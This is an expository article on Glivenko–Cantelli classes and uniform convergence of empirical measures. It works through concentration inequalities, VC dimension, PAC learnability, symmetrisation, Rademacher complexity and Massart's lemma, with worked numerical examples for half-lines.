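# Glivenko–Cantelli classes: uniform convergence of empirical measures, VC dimension and learnability

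## The problem: estimating many probabilities from one sample

A Glivenko–Cantelli class is a family of sets whose observed frequencies in a random sample all converge together to their true probabilities as the sample grows. It is named after Valery Glivenko and Francesco Paolo Cantelli, who proved in 1933 that the half-lines $(-\infty,t]$ form such a family for any data distribution. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis later studied when an arbitrary family of sets has this property, and their answer became a foundation of statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a rule fitted to examples performs on new data.

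Someone who fits a classifier searches many candidate sets and keeps one that agrees with the data. The ordinary law of large numbers applies to a set fixed in advance, but not to one chosen because it looked good on the sample. One way to justify the choice is to show that the sample frequencies of all the candidates are simultaneously close to their true probabilities. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) describe this problem in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, noting that Bernoulli's theorem handles one event, while many applications require estimating the probabilities of a whole class of events from the same sample.

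The data points $X_1,\dots,X_n$ are independent draws from a distribution $\mu$ on a set $\Omega$, called the domain. The domain is a standard Borel space, a technical condition that every Euclidean space and every countable set satisfy. The empirical measure $\mu_n$ assigns to each set $A$ the fraction of the data points in $A$.

### One event, then a million

Fix one event $A$. By the law of large numbers $\mu_n(A)$ tends to $\mu(A)$ with probability one, but the law gives no sample size. Wassily Hoeffding supplied one in 1963. Hoeffding's *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables* bounds the chance that a sum of independent bounded variables strays from its mean, using only the endpoints of their ranges. The number of sample points in $A$ is a sum of this kind, since each point contributes 0 or 1. With those endpoints, the two-sided formula in MathWorld's *Hoeffding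 Inequality* becomes

$$P\big(|\mu_n(A)-\mu(A)|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The proof applies Markov's inequality to $e^{\lambda(S-\mathbb{E}S)}$, where $S$ is the count and $\lambda>0$. Each summand lies between 0 and 1, so it multiplies the mean of this exponential by at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$. The probability that $S$ exceeds its mean by at least $n\varepsilon$ is therefore at most $e^{n\lambda^2/8-\lambda n\varepsilon}$. This bound is smallest at $\lambda=4\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The same bound holds for the probability that $S$ falls below its mean by at least $n\varepsilon$, and adding the two gives the factor 2.

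The right-hand side does not depend on $\mu$ or $A$. For error 0.05 and confidence 95%, setting the right-hand side equal to 0.05 gives $n=\ln 40/0.005\approx 737.8$, so 738 points are enough for one event.

Now take $M$ events. The chance that at least one of the $M$ estimates goes wrong is no larger than the sum of the $M$ separate chances (the union bound), so it is at most $2Me^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. This falls to $\delta$ once

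$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Estimating the probabilities of a million events with the same error and confidence takes 3,501 points, less than five times as many as for a single event. Each further factor of ten in $M$ adds only about 461 points, because the required sample size depends on the number of events only through its logarithm. *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2026) opens with the same calculation and draws the same conclusion.

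For an infinite class, though, the bound is infinite at every sample size, and an upper bound above 1 on a probability carries no information. The union bound adds up the failure probabilities as if no two failures ever happened together, so it greatly overestimates the chance of any failure when the sets resemble one another. A sample that gives a bad estimate for $(-\infty,0.500]$ will usually give a bad one for $(-\infty,0.501]$ too, but the bound counts both failures in full. The argument therefore leaves the infinite case open, and in fact the estimates are uniformly accurate for some infinite classes and not for others.

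### A class where every frequency converges and the class fails

Let $\mu$ be the uniform distribution on $[0,1]$ and let the class consist of all finite subsets of $[0,1]$. Any fixed set $C$ in the class has probability zero, and with probability one no sample point ever lands in it. The estimate $\mu_n(C)=0$ is then exactly correct for every $n$.

But the sample $\{X_1,\dots,X_n\}$ is itself a finite set with frequency 1 and probability 0, so the largest gap over the class is 1 at every sample size. Van Handel (2010) points out in *The universal Glivenko-Cantelli property* that uniform convergence over this class fails for every non-atomic distribution, meaning one that gives probability zero to each single point.

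Both statements can hold because "with probability one" allows an exceptional event of probability zero, and each set $C$ has a different one. The exceptional event for $C$ consists of the samples that contain a point of $C$. There are uncountably many of these events, and together they cover every possible sample.

Uniform convergence can fail even for a countable class. If we replace the finite sets with finite unions of intervals with rational endpoints, the class is countable, so with probability one every set's frequency converges to its probability. Yet for any given sample, we can cover each sample point with an interval from this class and keep the total length below 0.01. The union of these intervals has frequency 1 and probability under 0.01, so at every sample size some set's frequency is off by more than 0.99. The open subsets of $[0,1]$, one of the first examples in Vapnik and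 Chervonenkis, fail for the same reason.

### Half-lines: the theorem of 1933

The half-lines $(-\infty,t]$ are also an infinite class, an uncountable one, and for them everything works. Their probabilities make up the distribution function $F(t)=\mu((-\infty,t])$, and their frequencies make up the empirical distribution function $F_n(t)$, a staircase that rises by $1/n$ at each data point. The Glivenko–Cantelli theorem is that, for every $F$,

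$$\sup_{t}|F_n(t)-F(t)|\to 0\quad\text{with probability one.}$$

Glivenko proved this for continuous $F$ and Cantelli for general $F$. According to Richard Dudley's MIT lecture notes *Empirical Distribution Functions, Kolmogorov–Smirnov Tests, and the Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon Test* (2012), both papers appeared in an Italian actuarial journal that Cantelli edited, and Cantelli knew of Glivenko's result early. The *Encyclopedia of Statistical Sciences* entry *Glivenko–Cantelli Theorems* (2006), by Peter Gaenssler and Jon Wellner, reports that Michel Loève called the theorem the "central statistical theorem" and Alfréd Rényi the "fundamental statistical theorem". It means that one can recover an entire distribution from data without assuming that it is normal, exponential, or of any other particular form.

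The proof in the MIT notes has two steps, and the first reduces the problem to the uniform distribution on $[0,1]$. Let $F^{\leftarrow}(u)=\inf\{x:F(x)\ge u\}$ be the quantile function. If $U$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, then $F^{\leftarrow}(U)$ has distribution function $F$, because $F^{\leftarrow}(U)\le x$ exactly when $U\le F(x)$. So we can assume that each $X_i$ equals $F^{\leftarrow}(U_i)$ for independent uniform variables $U_i$. The fraction of the $X_i$ at or below $x$ then equals the fraction of the $U_i$ at or below $F(x)$, so the gap between this fraction and $F(x)$ is the same in both cases.

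The second step is the grid. Given $\varepsilon$, choose $k$ with $1/k<\varepsilon/2$ and look only at the points $0,1/k,2/k,\dots,1$. (On the original line these correspond to quantiles of $F$, at levels spaced $1/k$ apart.) That leaves finitely many events. The law of large numbers applies to each, so with probability one there is a sample size beyond which all the grid frequencies are within $\varepsilon/2$ of the truth. Write $U_n(t)$ for the fraction of the $U_i$ at or below $t$. Any other $t$ lies between two neighbours $(j-1)/k$ and $j/k$, and $U_n(t)$ never decreases in $t$, so

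$$\tfrac{j-1}{k}-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}<U_n\big(\tfrac{j-1}{k}\big)\le U_n(t)\le U_n\big(\tfrac{j}{k}\big)<\tfrac{j}{k}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

Both outer expressions are within $\varepsilon$ of $t$, so $U_n(t)$ is too. Repeating the argument for $\varepsilon=1/2,1/3,1/4,\dots$ discards only countably many events of probability zero, and their union also has probability zero.

The proof relies mainly on monotonicity, but monotone functions can converge at every point without converging uniformly when the limit has a jump. In an example from the MIT notes, the distribution function with a single jump at $-1/n$ converges at every point $x$ to the one with a single jump at 0, yet the two functions differ by 1 between the jumps. The first step of the proof is useful because the uniform distribution function has no jumps.

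### How large a sample the whole curve needs

The grid argument can yield a sample size through the union bound, but a wasteful one. Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz did far better in 1956. They proved that for some constant $C$, the same for every $n$ and every $F$,

$$P\Big(\sup_t|F_n(t)-F(t)|>\varepsilon\Big)\le C\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

They left $C$ unspecified, and for a long time the known values were larger than necessary. In their encyclopedia entry, Gaenssler and Wellner still give $C=58$ and say the best value is unknown. With $C=58$, an error of 0.04 at 90% confidence requires 1,989 sample points. Massart (1990), in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, proved that $C=2$ is valid for every $\varepsilon$ and that no smaller constant is, which reduces the requirement to 937 points. For overshoots alone, where $F_n$ exceeds $F$, Massart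 proved the bound with constant 1, as Birnbaum and McCarty had conjectured in 1958, but only where the bound is at most one half. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (2024) gives a one-sided bound without that restriction.

With $C=2$, the right-hand side is $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, the same as Hoeffding's bound for a single event. The 738 points that Hoeffding's inequality requires for one event are therefore enough to estimate the entire distribution function, which involves infinitely many events, to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The union bound required 3,501 points for a million events and gave no guarantee for infinitely many.

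The two bounds agree partly because Hoeffding's is loose for a single event. In the worst case, where the event has probability one half, the normal approximation puts the requirement at about 385 points. For the whole curve, 738 is close to exact when $F$ is continuous. In the MIT notes' comparison at the 5% level, Massart's bound gives a probability of 0.05000041, and the limiting distribution of the largest gap gives 0.04999963. Controlling all half-lines at once therefore takes only about twice as much data as controlling a single event of probability one half.

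The grid argument depends on the order of the line. Half-lines are nested, so any one of them lies between two grid members, and its frequency lies between theirs. Finite sets are not nested in this way. A general theory needs another criterion for when an infinite class contains only a limited number of really different sets.

### Glivenko–Cantelli classes: one distribution, every distribution, and uniformly

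A concept is a measurable subset of the domain, and a concept class $\mathcal{C}$ is a family of concepts; the half-lines are one example. Write

$$D_n(\mathcal{C},\mu)=\sup_{C\in\mathcal{C}}|\mu_n(C)-\mu(C)|$$

for the largest gap over the class. The class is Glivenko–Cantelli for $\mu$ if $D_n(\mathcal{C},\mu)$ tends to zero as $n$ grows. Van Handel asks for convergence with probability one and Vapnik and Chervonenkis mainly for convergence in probability; for classes of sets the two requirements agree under mild measurability conditions.

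Whether a class is Glivenko–Cantelli can depend on $\mu$. The convex subsets of the plane, for example, are Glivenko–Cantelli for the uniform distribution on a disc but not for the uniform distribution on its bounding circle. The result for the disc follows from a 1962 theorem of Ranga Rao, cited by Gaenssler and Wellner, which covers every non-atomic distribution that gives probability zero to the boundary of each convex set. On the circle, the polygon with its corners at the sample points is convex and contains the whole sample, but it meets the circle only at those corners, so its frequency is 1 and its probability is 0.

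Two stronger properties ask for convergence under all distributions. Dudley, Giné and Zinn (1991), in *Uniform and Universal Glivenko-Cantelli Classes*, define both, and the difference lies entirely in the order of the quantifiers:

- $\mathcal{C}$ is a **universal** Glivenko–Cantelli class if for every $\mu$, and for all $\varepsilon,\delta>0$, there is an $N$ such that $P(D_n(\mathcal{C},\mu)>\varepsilon)\le\delta$ whenever $n\ge N$.
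- $\mathcal{C}$ is a **uniform** Glivenko–Cantelli class if for all $\varepsilon,\delta>0$ there is an $N$ such that, for every $\mu$, $P(D_n(\mathcal{C},\mu)>\varepsilon)\le\delta$ whenever $n\ge N$.

In the universal case, $N$ may depend on $\mu$. Since $\mu$ is usually unknown, we know that a large enough sample will work but not how large it has to be. In the uniform case, we can choose the sample size before seeing any data. The half-lines are a uniform class because the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound does not depend on $F$.

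The finite subsets of the natural numbers $\mathbb{N}$ form a universal Glivenko–Cantelli class but not a uniform one. Given any distribution on $\mathbb{N}$, choose a finite block $\{1,\dots,m\}$ that contains all but $\varepsilon$ of the probability. The block has finitely many subsets, so their frequencies converge uniformly to their probabilities, and the numbers outside the block eventually add little more than $\varepsilon$ to any gap between frequency and probability. The class is therefore universal. To see that it is not uniform, fix a sample size $n$ and let $\mu$ be uniform on $\{1,\dots,2n\}$. The sample contains at most half of these numbers, so as a set it has frequency 1 and probability at most one half. Thus for every $n$ there is a distribution under which the gap is at least 0.5, and no single sample size $N$ is large enough for all distributions. The finite subsets of $[0,1]$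 are not even a universal class, because under any non-atomic distribution the sample itself has frequency 1 and probability 0 at every sample size.

### Shattering and VC dimension

Finite sets cause trouble because they can pick out any subset of a sample. A class $\mathcal{C}$ shatters a finite set $S$ if every subset of $S$, including the empty set and $S$ itself, equals $C\cap S$ for some $C$ in $\mathcal{C}$. Closed intervals on the line shatter $\{1,2\}$ because an interval can contain neither point, either one alone, or both. They do not shatter $\{1,2,3\}$ because an interval that contains 1 and 3 must also contain 2.

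The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, of $\mathcal{C}$ is the size of the largest finite set that $\mathcal{C}$ shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. Intervals have dimension 2. Half-lines $(-\infty,t]$ have dimension 1, since any half-line that contains the right-hand point of a pair also contains the left-hand one. Half-planes have dimension 3 and, as Alon and colleagues recall, half-spaces in $d$-dimensional space have dimension $d+1$. The class of all finite subsets of $[0,1]$ has infinite dimension, as does the class of all finite subsets of $\mathbb{N}$.

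The definition requires only one shattered set of the given size. Half-planes cannot shatter three points on a straight line, because any half-plane containing the outer two also contains the middle one, but they shatter the corners of any triangle, which is enough for dimension 3. The dimension involves no probability. Vapnik and Chervonenkis count how many subsets of $r$ points a class can pick out. The half-lines pick out $r+1$, and the open subsets of $[0,1]$ pick out all $2^r$.

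### What it means to learn a class

Leslie Valiant proposed the formal model of learning from examples that the field now uses (Kulkarni 1989, *On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions*). Benedek and Itai then studied the version with one fixed distribution. The definitions below follow *PAC learnability versus VC dimension* (Pestov 2011).

The target concept $C$ is an unknown member of $\mathcal{C}$. The learner sees $n$ random points, each labelled 1 if it lies in $C$ and 0 if not. A learning rule is a map $\mathcal{L}$ from labelled samples to concepts in $\mathcal{C}$. For half-lines, one rule returns $(-\infty,m]$, where $m$ is the largest point labelled 1. If no point is labelled 1, it returns the empty set, which we add to the class. The error of the rule's answer $H$ is $\mu(H\,\triangle\,C)$, where the symmetric difference $H\,\triangle\,C$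 is the set of points that lie in exactly one of $H$ and $C$. This is the probability that $H$ mislabels the next random point.

A class is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable under $\mu$ if there is a rule such that, for all $\varepsilon,\delta>0$, there is an $N$ such that, for every target $C$ in the class and every $n\ge N$, the rule's error exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$. The same $N$ must work for every target. The class is distribution-free PAC learnable if one rule and one $N$ also work for every $\mu$. The quantifiers are in the same order as in the uniform Glivenko–Cantelli property, but the rule must also be chosen without knowing $\mu$.

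The half-line rule passes the stronger test. Its answer always lies inside the target, and its error exceeds $\varepsilon$ only if no sample point falls in a stretch of probability at least $\varepsilon$ at the target's right-hand end. This happens with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so 59 points are enough for error at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues showed in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* that finite VC dimension is the essential condition for this distribution-free form of learnability.

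The half-line rule is also consistent, meaning that its answer agrees with every label in the sample, whichever concept in the class produced the labels. A class is consistently learnable, under one distribution or under all, if every consistent rule learns it in the PAC sense. This is a stronger condition than PAC learnability, which requires only that some rule learns the class.

The finite subsets of $[0,1]$ under the uniform distribution show that these notions can differ. The class is not Glivenko–Cantelli, because it contains the set of sample points, which has empirical measure 1 but probability 0 for every sample size. It is still consistently learnable, because the target and the answer are both finite, so the error is always zero. Suppose the full interval $[0,1]$ is added to the class. The rule that returns exactly the points labelled 1 is still consistent, but when the target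 is $[0,1]$ it returns a finite set, which has error 1 however many examples the rule gets. A modified rule returns $[0,1]$ when all the labels are 1, and otherwise returns the points labelled 1. With probability one, this rule has zero error on any target after a single example. The enlarged class is therefore PAC learnable under the uniform distribution, but it is neither consistently learnable nor Glivenko–Cantelli.

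## Symmetrisation: testing a class against random labels

Symmetrisation works for any class, unlike the grid argument for half-lines. It bounds the largest gap between frequency and probability by how well the class can fit coin-flip labels. The unknown distribution then affects the bound only through the sample points it generates.

### Replacing the true probability with a second sample

Two sets that contain exactly the same sample points can have very different probabilities, so the gaps $\mu_n(C)-\mu(C)$ can take infinitely many values on a single sample. Vapnik and Chervonenkis removed $\mu(C)$ by imagining a second sample $X_1',\dots,X_n'$, drawn independently from the same distribution. This sample, now usually called the ghost sample, exists only in the proof. Let $\mu_n'(C)$ be the frequency of $C$ in it. The difference $\mu_n(C)-\mu_n'(C)$ depends only on which of the $2n$ points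 lie in $C$, so it takes finitely many values.

To see why the replacement is legitimate, suppose the first sample is misleading, so that some set $A$ in the class has a frequency more than $\varepsilon$ away from its probability. The choice of $A$ depends only on the first sample. For the second sample $A$ is therefore a set fixed in advance, and an ordinary one-set inequality applies to it. By Chebyshev's inequality, if $n\ge 2/\varepsilon^2$, the frequency of $A$ in the second sample is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\mu(A)$ with probability at least one half. When that happens, the two frequencies of $A$ differ by more than $\varepsilon/2$. It follows that

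$$P\big(D_n(\mathcal{C},\mu)>\varepsilon\big)\le 2\,P\Big(\sup_{C\in\mathcal{C}}|\mu_n(C)-\mu_n'(C)|>\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big).$$

The same idea is shorter with averages in place of probabilities. Write $\mathbb{E}'$ for the average over the ghost sample alone. Since $\mu(C)=\mathbb{E}'\mu_n'(C)$,

$$\sup_{C}\big(\mu_n(C)-\mu(C)\big)=\sup_{C}\,\mathbb{E}'\big(\mu_n(C)-\mu_n'(C)\big)\le\mathbb{E}'\sup_{C}\big(\mu_n(C)-\mu_n'(C)\big).$$

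The inequality holds because the set can vary with the ghost sample on the right-hand side but must be the same for all ghost samples in the middle expression.

### Swapping pairs at random

Let $1_C(x)$ be 1 if $x$ lies in $C$ and 0 otherwise. The difference between the two frequencies is

$$\mu_n(C)-\mu_n'(C)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(1_C(X_i)-1_C(X_i')\big).$$

If we swap $X_i$ with $X_i'$, the $i$-th term changes sign. The swap does not change the joint distribution of the $2n$ points, because all of them are independent draws from $\mu$. So the expected supremum stays the same whichever pairs we swap, and it also stays the same if we flip a fair coin for each pair to decide. Let $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_n$ be independent signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with probability one half. Then

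$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{C}\big(\mu_n(C)-\mu_n'(C)\big)=\mathbb{E}\sup_{C}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\eta_i\big(1_C(X_i)-1_C(X_i')\big).$$

The right-hand side is at most the sum of two separate suprema, one over the terms $\eta_i1_C(X_i)$ and one over the terms $-\eta_i1_C(X_i')$. The signs $-\eta_i$ are as random as the signs $\eta_i$, so both suprema have the same expectation. This common value is the Rademacher complexity of the class, named after the mathematician Hans Rademacher. For a fixed sample, the empirical Rademacher complexity averages over the signs only:

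$$\hat R_n(\mathcal{C})=\mathbb{E}_\eta\sup_{C\in\mathcal{C}}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\eta_i1_C(X_i),\qquad R_n(\mathcal{C})=\mathbb{E}\,\hat R_n(\mathcal{C}).$$

Putting the steps together gives

$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{C\in\mathcal{C}}\big(\mu_n(C)-\mu(C)\big)\le 2R_n(\mathcal{C}).$$

The same argument with the roles of $\mu_n$ and $\mu$ exchanged gives the same bound for the gap in the other direction.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis averaged over all $(2n)!$ orderings of the double sample instead of using random signs. This leads to a counting estimate that they omit, calling it simple but long. Their bound on $P(D_n>\varepsilon)$ is $4\,m(2n)\,e^{-n\varepsilon^2/8}$, where $m(2n)$ is the largest number of different subsets that the class can pick out from $2n$ points. Mendelson, in *A Few Notes on Statistical Learning Theory*, credits Evarist Giné and Joel Zinn with the random-sign argument. Random signs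 help because, once the sample is fixed, the only randomness left is in $n$ independent coin flips, whose sums are easy to control.

### What Rademacher complexity measures

Label each sample point 1 if its sign is $+1$ and 0 if its sign is $-1$. Let $\mathrm{err}(C)$ be the fraction of sample points on which $C$ disagrees with these labels, and let $\bar\eta$ be the average of the signs. Counting the four combinations of label and membership gives

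$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\eta_i1_C(X_i)=\frac12+\frac{\bar\eta}{2}-\mathrm{err}(C).$$

Since $\bar\eta$ has mean zero, taking the best $C$ and averaging over the coin flips leaves

$$\hat R_n(\mathcal{C})=\frac12-\mathbb{E}_\eta\min_{C\in\mathcal{C}}\mathrm{err}(C).$$

Any concept chosen before we flip the coins gets half of the labels wrong on average. The complexity is how far the error rate falls below one half, on average, when we pick the best concept in the class after the flips. A class with a single concept has complexity 0. A class that shatters the sample fits every labelling without error and has complexity 1/2, the largest possible value. The bound $2R_n$ is then 1, which is trivial because the gap is between two numbers in $[0,1]$. The class of finite subsets of $[0,1]$ has complexity 1/2 under the uniform distribution at every sample size, because the sample points are distinct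 with probability one and every labelling of distinct points matches some finite set.

Definitions of Rademacher complexity differ, and so do the constants in the bounds. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, multiply the sum by $2/n$ and take its absolute value. They interpret the result as the extent to which some function in the class can correlate with a noise sequence. Mendelson's survey also takes absolute values but divides by $\sqrt n$. With absolute values, even a single concept of positive probability has positive complexity, of order $1/\sqrt n$ when the sum is divided by $n$.

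### Glivenko–Cantelli classes cannot fit coin flips

A small Rademacher complexity guarantees a small expected gap, and the converse also holds. The coin flips divide the sample into a heads group and a tails group, each a random sample from $\mu$. If frequencies converge uniformly over the class, then every concept contains nearly the same fraction of both groups, so no concept can separate heads from tails.

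To turn this into an inequality, add and subtract $\mu(C)$:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\eta_i1_C(X_i)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\eta_i\big(1_C(X_i)-\mu(C)\big)+\bar\eta\,\mu(C).$$

The last term is at most $\bar\eta$ when $\bar\eta$ is positive and at most 0 otherwise. Its supremum therefore has expectation at most $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}|\bar\eta|$, which is no more than $1/(2\sqrt n)$ because $\bar\eta$ has variance $1/n$. In the other term, bring back the ghost sample and replace $\mu(C)$ in the $i$-th summand with $1_C(X_i')$. As before, this can only increase the expected supremum. Undoing the swaps then turns the sum into $\mu_n(C)-\mu_n'(C)$, and both frequencies are close to $\mu(C)$: the first is within the largest gap on the real sample and the second within the largest gap on the ghost sample. So

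$$R_n(\mathcal{C})\le 2\,\mathbb{E}D_n(\mathcal{C},\mu)+\frac{1}{2\sqrt n}.$$

If the class is Glivenko–Cantelli for $\mu$, then $D_n$ tends to zero in probability. Since $D_n$ never exceeds 1, its expectation also tends to zero, and therefore so does $R_n$.

### From the average gap to the gap on one sample

A bound on the expected gap still allows a large gap on the sample at hand, so the argument also needs concentration, which means that the largest gap is nearly the same on almost all samples. Moving one sample point changes the frequency of each set by at most $1/n$, so it changes $\sup_C(\mu_n(C)-\mu(C))$ by at most $1/n$, however large the class is.

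McDiarmid's inequality (1989), which Bartlett and Mendelson use for this step, applies to any function of independent variables that changes by at most $c_i$ when only the $i$-th variable changes. The probability that such a function exceeds its mean by $t$ or more is at most $\exp(-2t^2/\sum_i c_i^2)$. When every $c_i$ is $1/n$, this is $e^{-2nt^2}$, which is also Hoeffding's bound on the probability that the empirical frequency of a single event exceeds its true probability by $t$ or more. The proof follows the expected value of the largest gap as the sample points are revealed one at a time. Given the points already seen, each new point changes this expectation by an amount that lies in an interval of length $1/n$, and these changes replace the independent summands in Hoeffding's proof.

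Allow a failure probability of $\delta/2$ for each direction of the gap. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_n(\mathcal{C},\mu)\le 2R_n(\mathcal{C})+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The second term tends to zero for every class, so a class is Glivenko–Cantelli for $\mu$ exactly when $R_n(\mathcal{C})$ tends to zero under $\mu$. It also follows that convergence in probability and convergence with probability one are equivalent here. If $D_n$ tends to zero in probability, then $R_n$ tends to zero. The probability that $D_n$ exceeds $2R_n+\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, and these probabilities have a finite sum over $n$. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability one $D_n$ exceeds $2R_n+\varepsilon$ for only finitely many $n$.

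None of the constants depends on $\mu$, so the same argument settles the uniform property. Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher Averages and Phase Transitions in Glivenko–Cantelli Classes*, states that a class is uniformly Glivenko–Cantelli exactly when its Rademacher complexity tends to zero uniformly over all distributions. For the finite subsets of $\mathbb{N}$, which form a universal class but not a uniform one, the complexity tends to zero under each distribution but not uniformly.

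### Estimating the complexity from data

The definition of $R_n$ still contains an average over samples from the unknown $\mu$. However, $\hat R_n$ also changes by at most $1/n$ when one sample point changes, so McDiarmid's inequality applies to it too. Splitting $\delta$ among three possible failures gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_n(\mathcal{C},\mu)\le 2\hat R_n(\mathcal{C})+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

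The right-hand side depends only on the sample and the class. Bartlett and Mendelson show that it can be estimated without averaging over the signs, from one sample and one round of coin flips. A round consists of attaching random labels to the data, finding the concept that fits them best, and recording its score $\frac1n\sum_i\eta_i1_C(X_i)$. With 10,000 points and the normalisation used here, a single round gives $R_n$ to within about 0.027 with 95% confidence. Bartlett and Mendelson also analyse a version without coin flips, which splits the sample into two halves and looks for the function whose average differs most between them, so that half of the real data takes the place of the ghost sample.

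Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson consider such estimates attractive because measures that ignore the distribution, such as the VC dimension, typically give conservative bounds, and measures that require knowing the distribution can't be used when it is unknown. But computing them means finding the best fit to random labels over the whole class, an optimisation that Bartlett and Mendelson describe as hard for interesting classes. They avoid this optimisation for decision trees and neural networks by bounding their complexity in terms of the complexity of the simpler functions that make them up.

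### Massart's lemma

A theoretical bound on $\hat R_n$ can start from a count. On a fixed sample, two concepts that contain the same sample points have the same score against any coin flips. An infinite class therefore behaves like a finite one, with one member for each labelling of the sample that it can produce. A lemma named after Pascal Massart, who also found the tight constant in the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, states that if the class produces $k$ labellings of the sample, then

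$$\hat R_n(\mathcal{C})\le\sqrt{\frac{2\ln k}{n}}.$$

For the proof, write each labelling as a vector $v$ of zeros and ones, and let $Z_v=\sum_i\eta_iv_i$. For any $\lambda>0$, Jensen's inequality and the fact that a maximum of positive numbers is at most their sum give

$$e^{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\max_vZ_v}\le\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda\max_vZ_v}\le\sum_v\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda Z_v}=\sum_v\prod_{i=1}^n\frac{e^{\lambda v_i}+e^{-\lambda v_i}}{2}.$$

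Comparing power series shows that $(e^x+e^{-x})/2\le e^{x^2/2}$, so each product is at most $e^{n\lambda^2/2}$ and the whole sum is at most $k\,e^{n\lambda^2/2}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\max_vZ_v\le\frac{\ln k}{\lambda}+\frac{n\lambda}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda=\sqrt{2\ln k/n}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2n\ln k}$. Dividing by $n$ finishes the proof.

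The bound depends on the number of labellings $k$ only through its logarithm, just as the union bound depended on the number of events. If $k$ grows at most polynomially in $n$, as it does when the VC dimension is finite, the complexity tends to zero. If the class produces all $2^n$ labellings, the lemma gives an upper bound of $\sqrt{2\ln 2}\approx 1.18$, which is uninformative because the complexity is never more than 1/2.

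### Half-lines with 10,000 points

Half-lines produce at most $n+1$ labellings of $n$ points. For $n=10{,}000$ that makes 10,001, and Massart's lemma gives $R_n\le\sqrt{2\ln 10{,}001/10{,}000}\approx0.043$. With $\delta=0.05$, the bound on the largest gap is

$$2(0.0429)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{20{,}000}}\approx0.0858+0.0136\approx0.10.$$

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality with Massart's constant gives 0.0136, about a seventh of the general bound. This equals the second term of the general bound, so the entire excess comes from $2R_n$.

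For half-lines we can calculate $R_n$ directly. Suppose the sample points are distinct, and we number them from left to right. The half-line containing the first $j$ points has the score $(\eta_1+\dots+\eta_j)/n$, so the best score is the highest point of an $n$-step random walk, divided by $n$. For large $n$ the expected highest point is about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$. This is roughly 79 for 10,000 steps, so $R_n$ is about 0.0079. Massart's lemma gives a bound more than five times as large.

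A factor of two in the loss comes from coding the labels as 0 and 1. Subtracting 1/2 from every entry of every vector $v$ shifts all the scores by the same random amount, which has mean zero, so the complexity is unchanged. The entries are now $\pm1/2$, and the same proof gives $\sqrt{\ln k/(2n)}$, half the original bound. The rest of the loss comes from replacing the maximum with a sum over all $k$ labellings. The sum treats the labellings as unrelated, though two neighbouring half-lines differ at only one sample point and have almost identical scores.

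| Method | Bound on the largest gap, half-lines, $n=10{,}000$, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Vapnik and Chervonenkis, double sample with permutations | 0.107 |
| Symmetrisation with Massart's lemma | 0.099 |
| The same, with labels coded as $\pm1/2$ | 0.057 |
| Symmetrisation with the actual value of $R_n$ | 0.029 |
| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality | 0.014 |

Symmetrisation also loosens the bound. For a continuous distribution, the expected one-sided gap at this sample size is about 0.0063, while $2R_n$ is about 0.016. This loss is a constant factor, but the loss in Massart's lemma grows with more data, since its bound shrinks like $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$ and the true gap like $1/\sqrt n$. Mendelson calls the usual route, approximating the class by finitely many functions and then applying the union bound, "horribly loose". The survey shows that the logarithm of $n$ is unnecessary for a class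 of VC dimension $d$, whose complexity is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$. The proof compares sets at many scales of closeness, so it uses the similarity between sets, which a plain count leaves out. The advantage of the general method, despite its looser constants, is that it never uses the order of the line.

### Why a class that fits noise badly can still learn

The well-behaved classes fit coin-flip labels badly, which doesn't count against them because such labels contain nothing to learn. In the learning problem, a single target concept labels every sample. If a half-line labels 10,000 points, some half-line fits all of them. If the labels are coin flips, the best half-line gets about 49% wrong on average, and the chance that any half-line fits perfectly is at most $10{,}001/2^{10{,}000}$. A perfect fit by a half-line is therefore strong evidence that the labels follow a pattern,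 whereas a perfect fit by a finite set is no evidence, because some finite set fits any labels on distinct points.

The bound makes this precise for any target $T$. A concept $C$ mislabels the points in $C\,\triangle\,T$, and

$$1_{C\triangle T}(x)=1_T(x)+\big(1-2\cdot1_T(x)\big)1_C(x).$$

When we multiply by random signs, the first term does not depend on $C$, so it averages to zero. The factor in front of $1_C(x)$ is $+1$ or $-1$, so it only flips some of the random signs, which leaves their distribution unchanged. The class of all error sets $C\,\triangle\,T$ therefore has the same Rademacher complexity as $\mathcal{C}$. For any target $T$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every concept's error rate on the sample is within $2R_n+\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of its true error.

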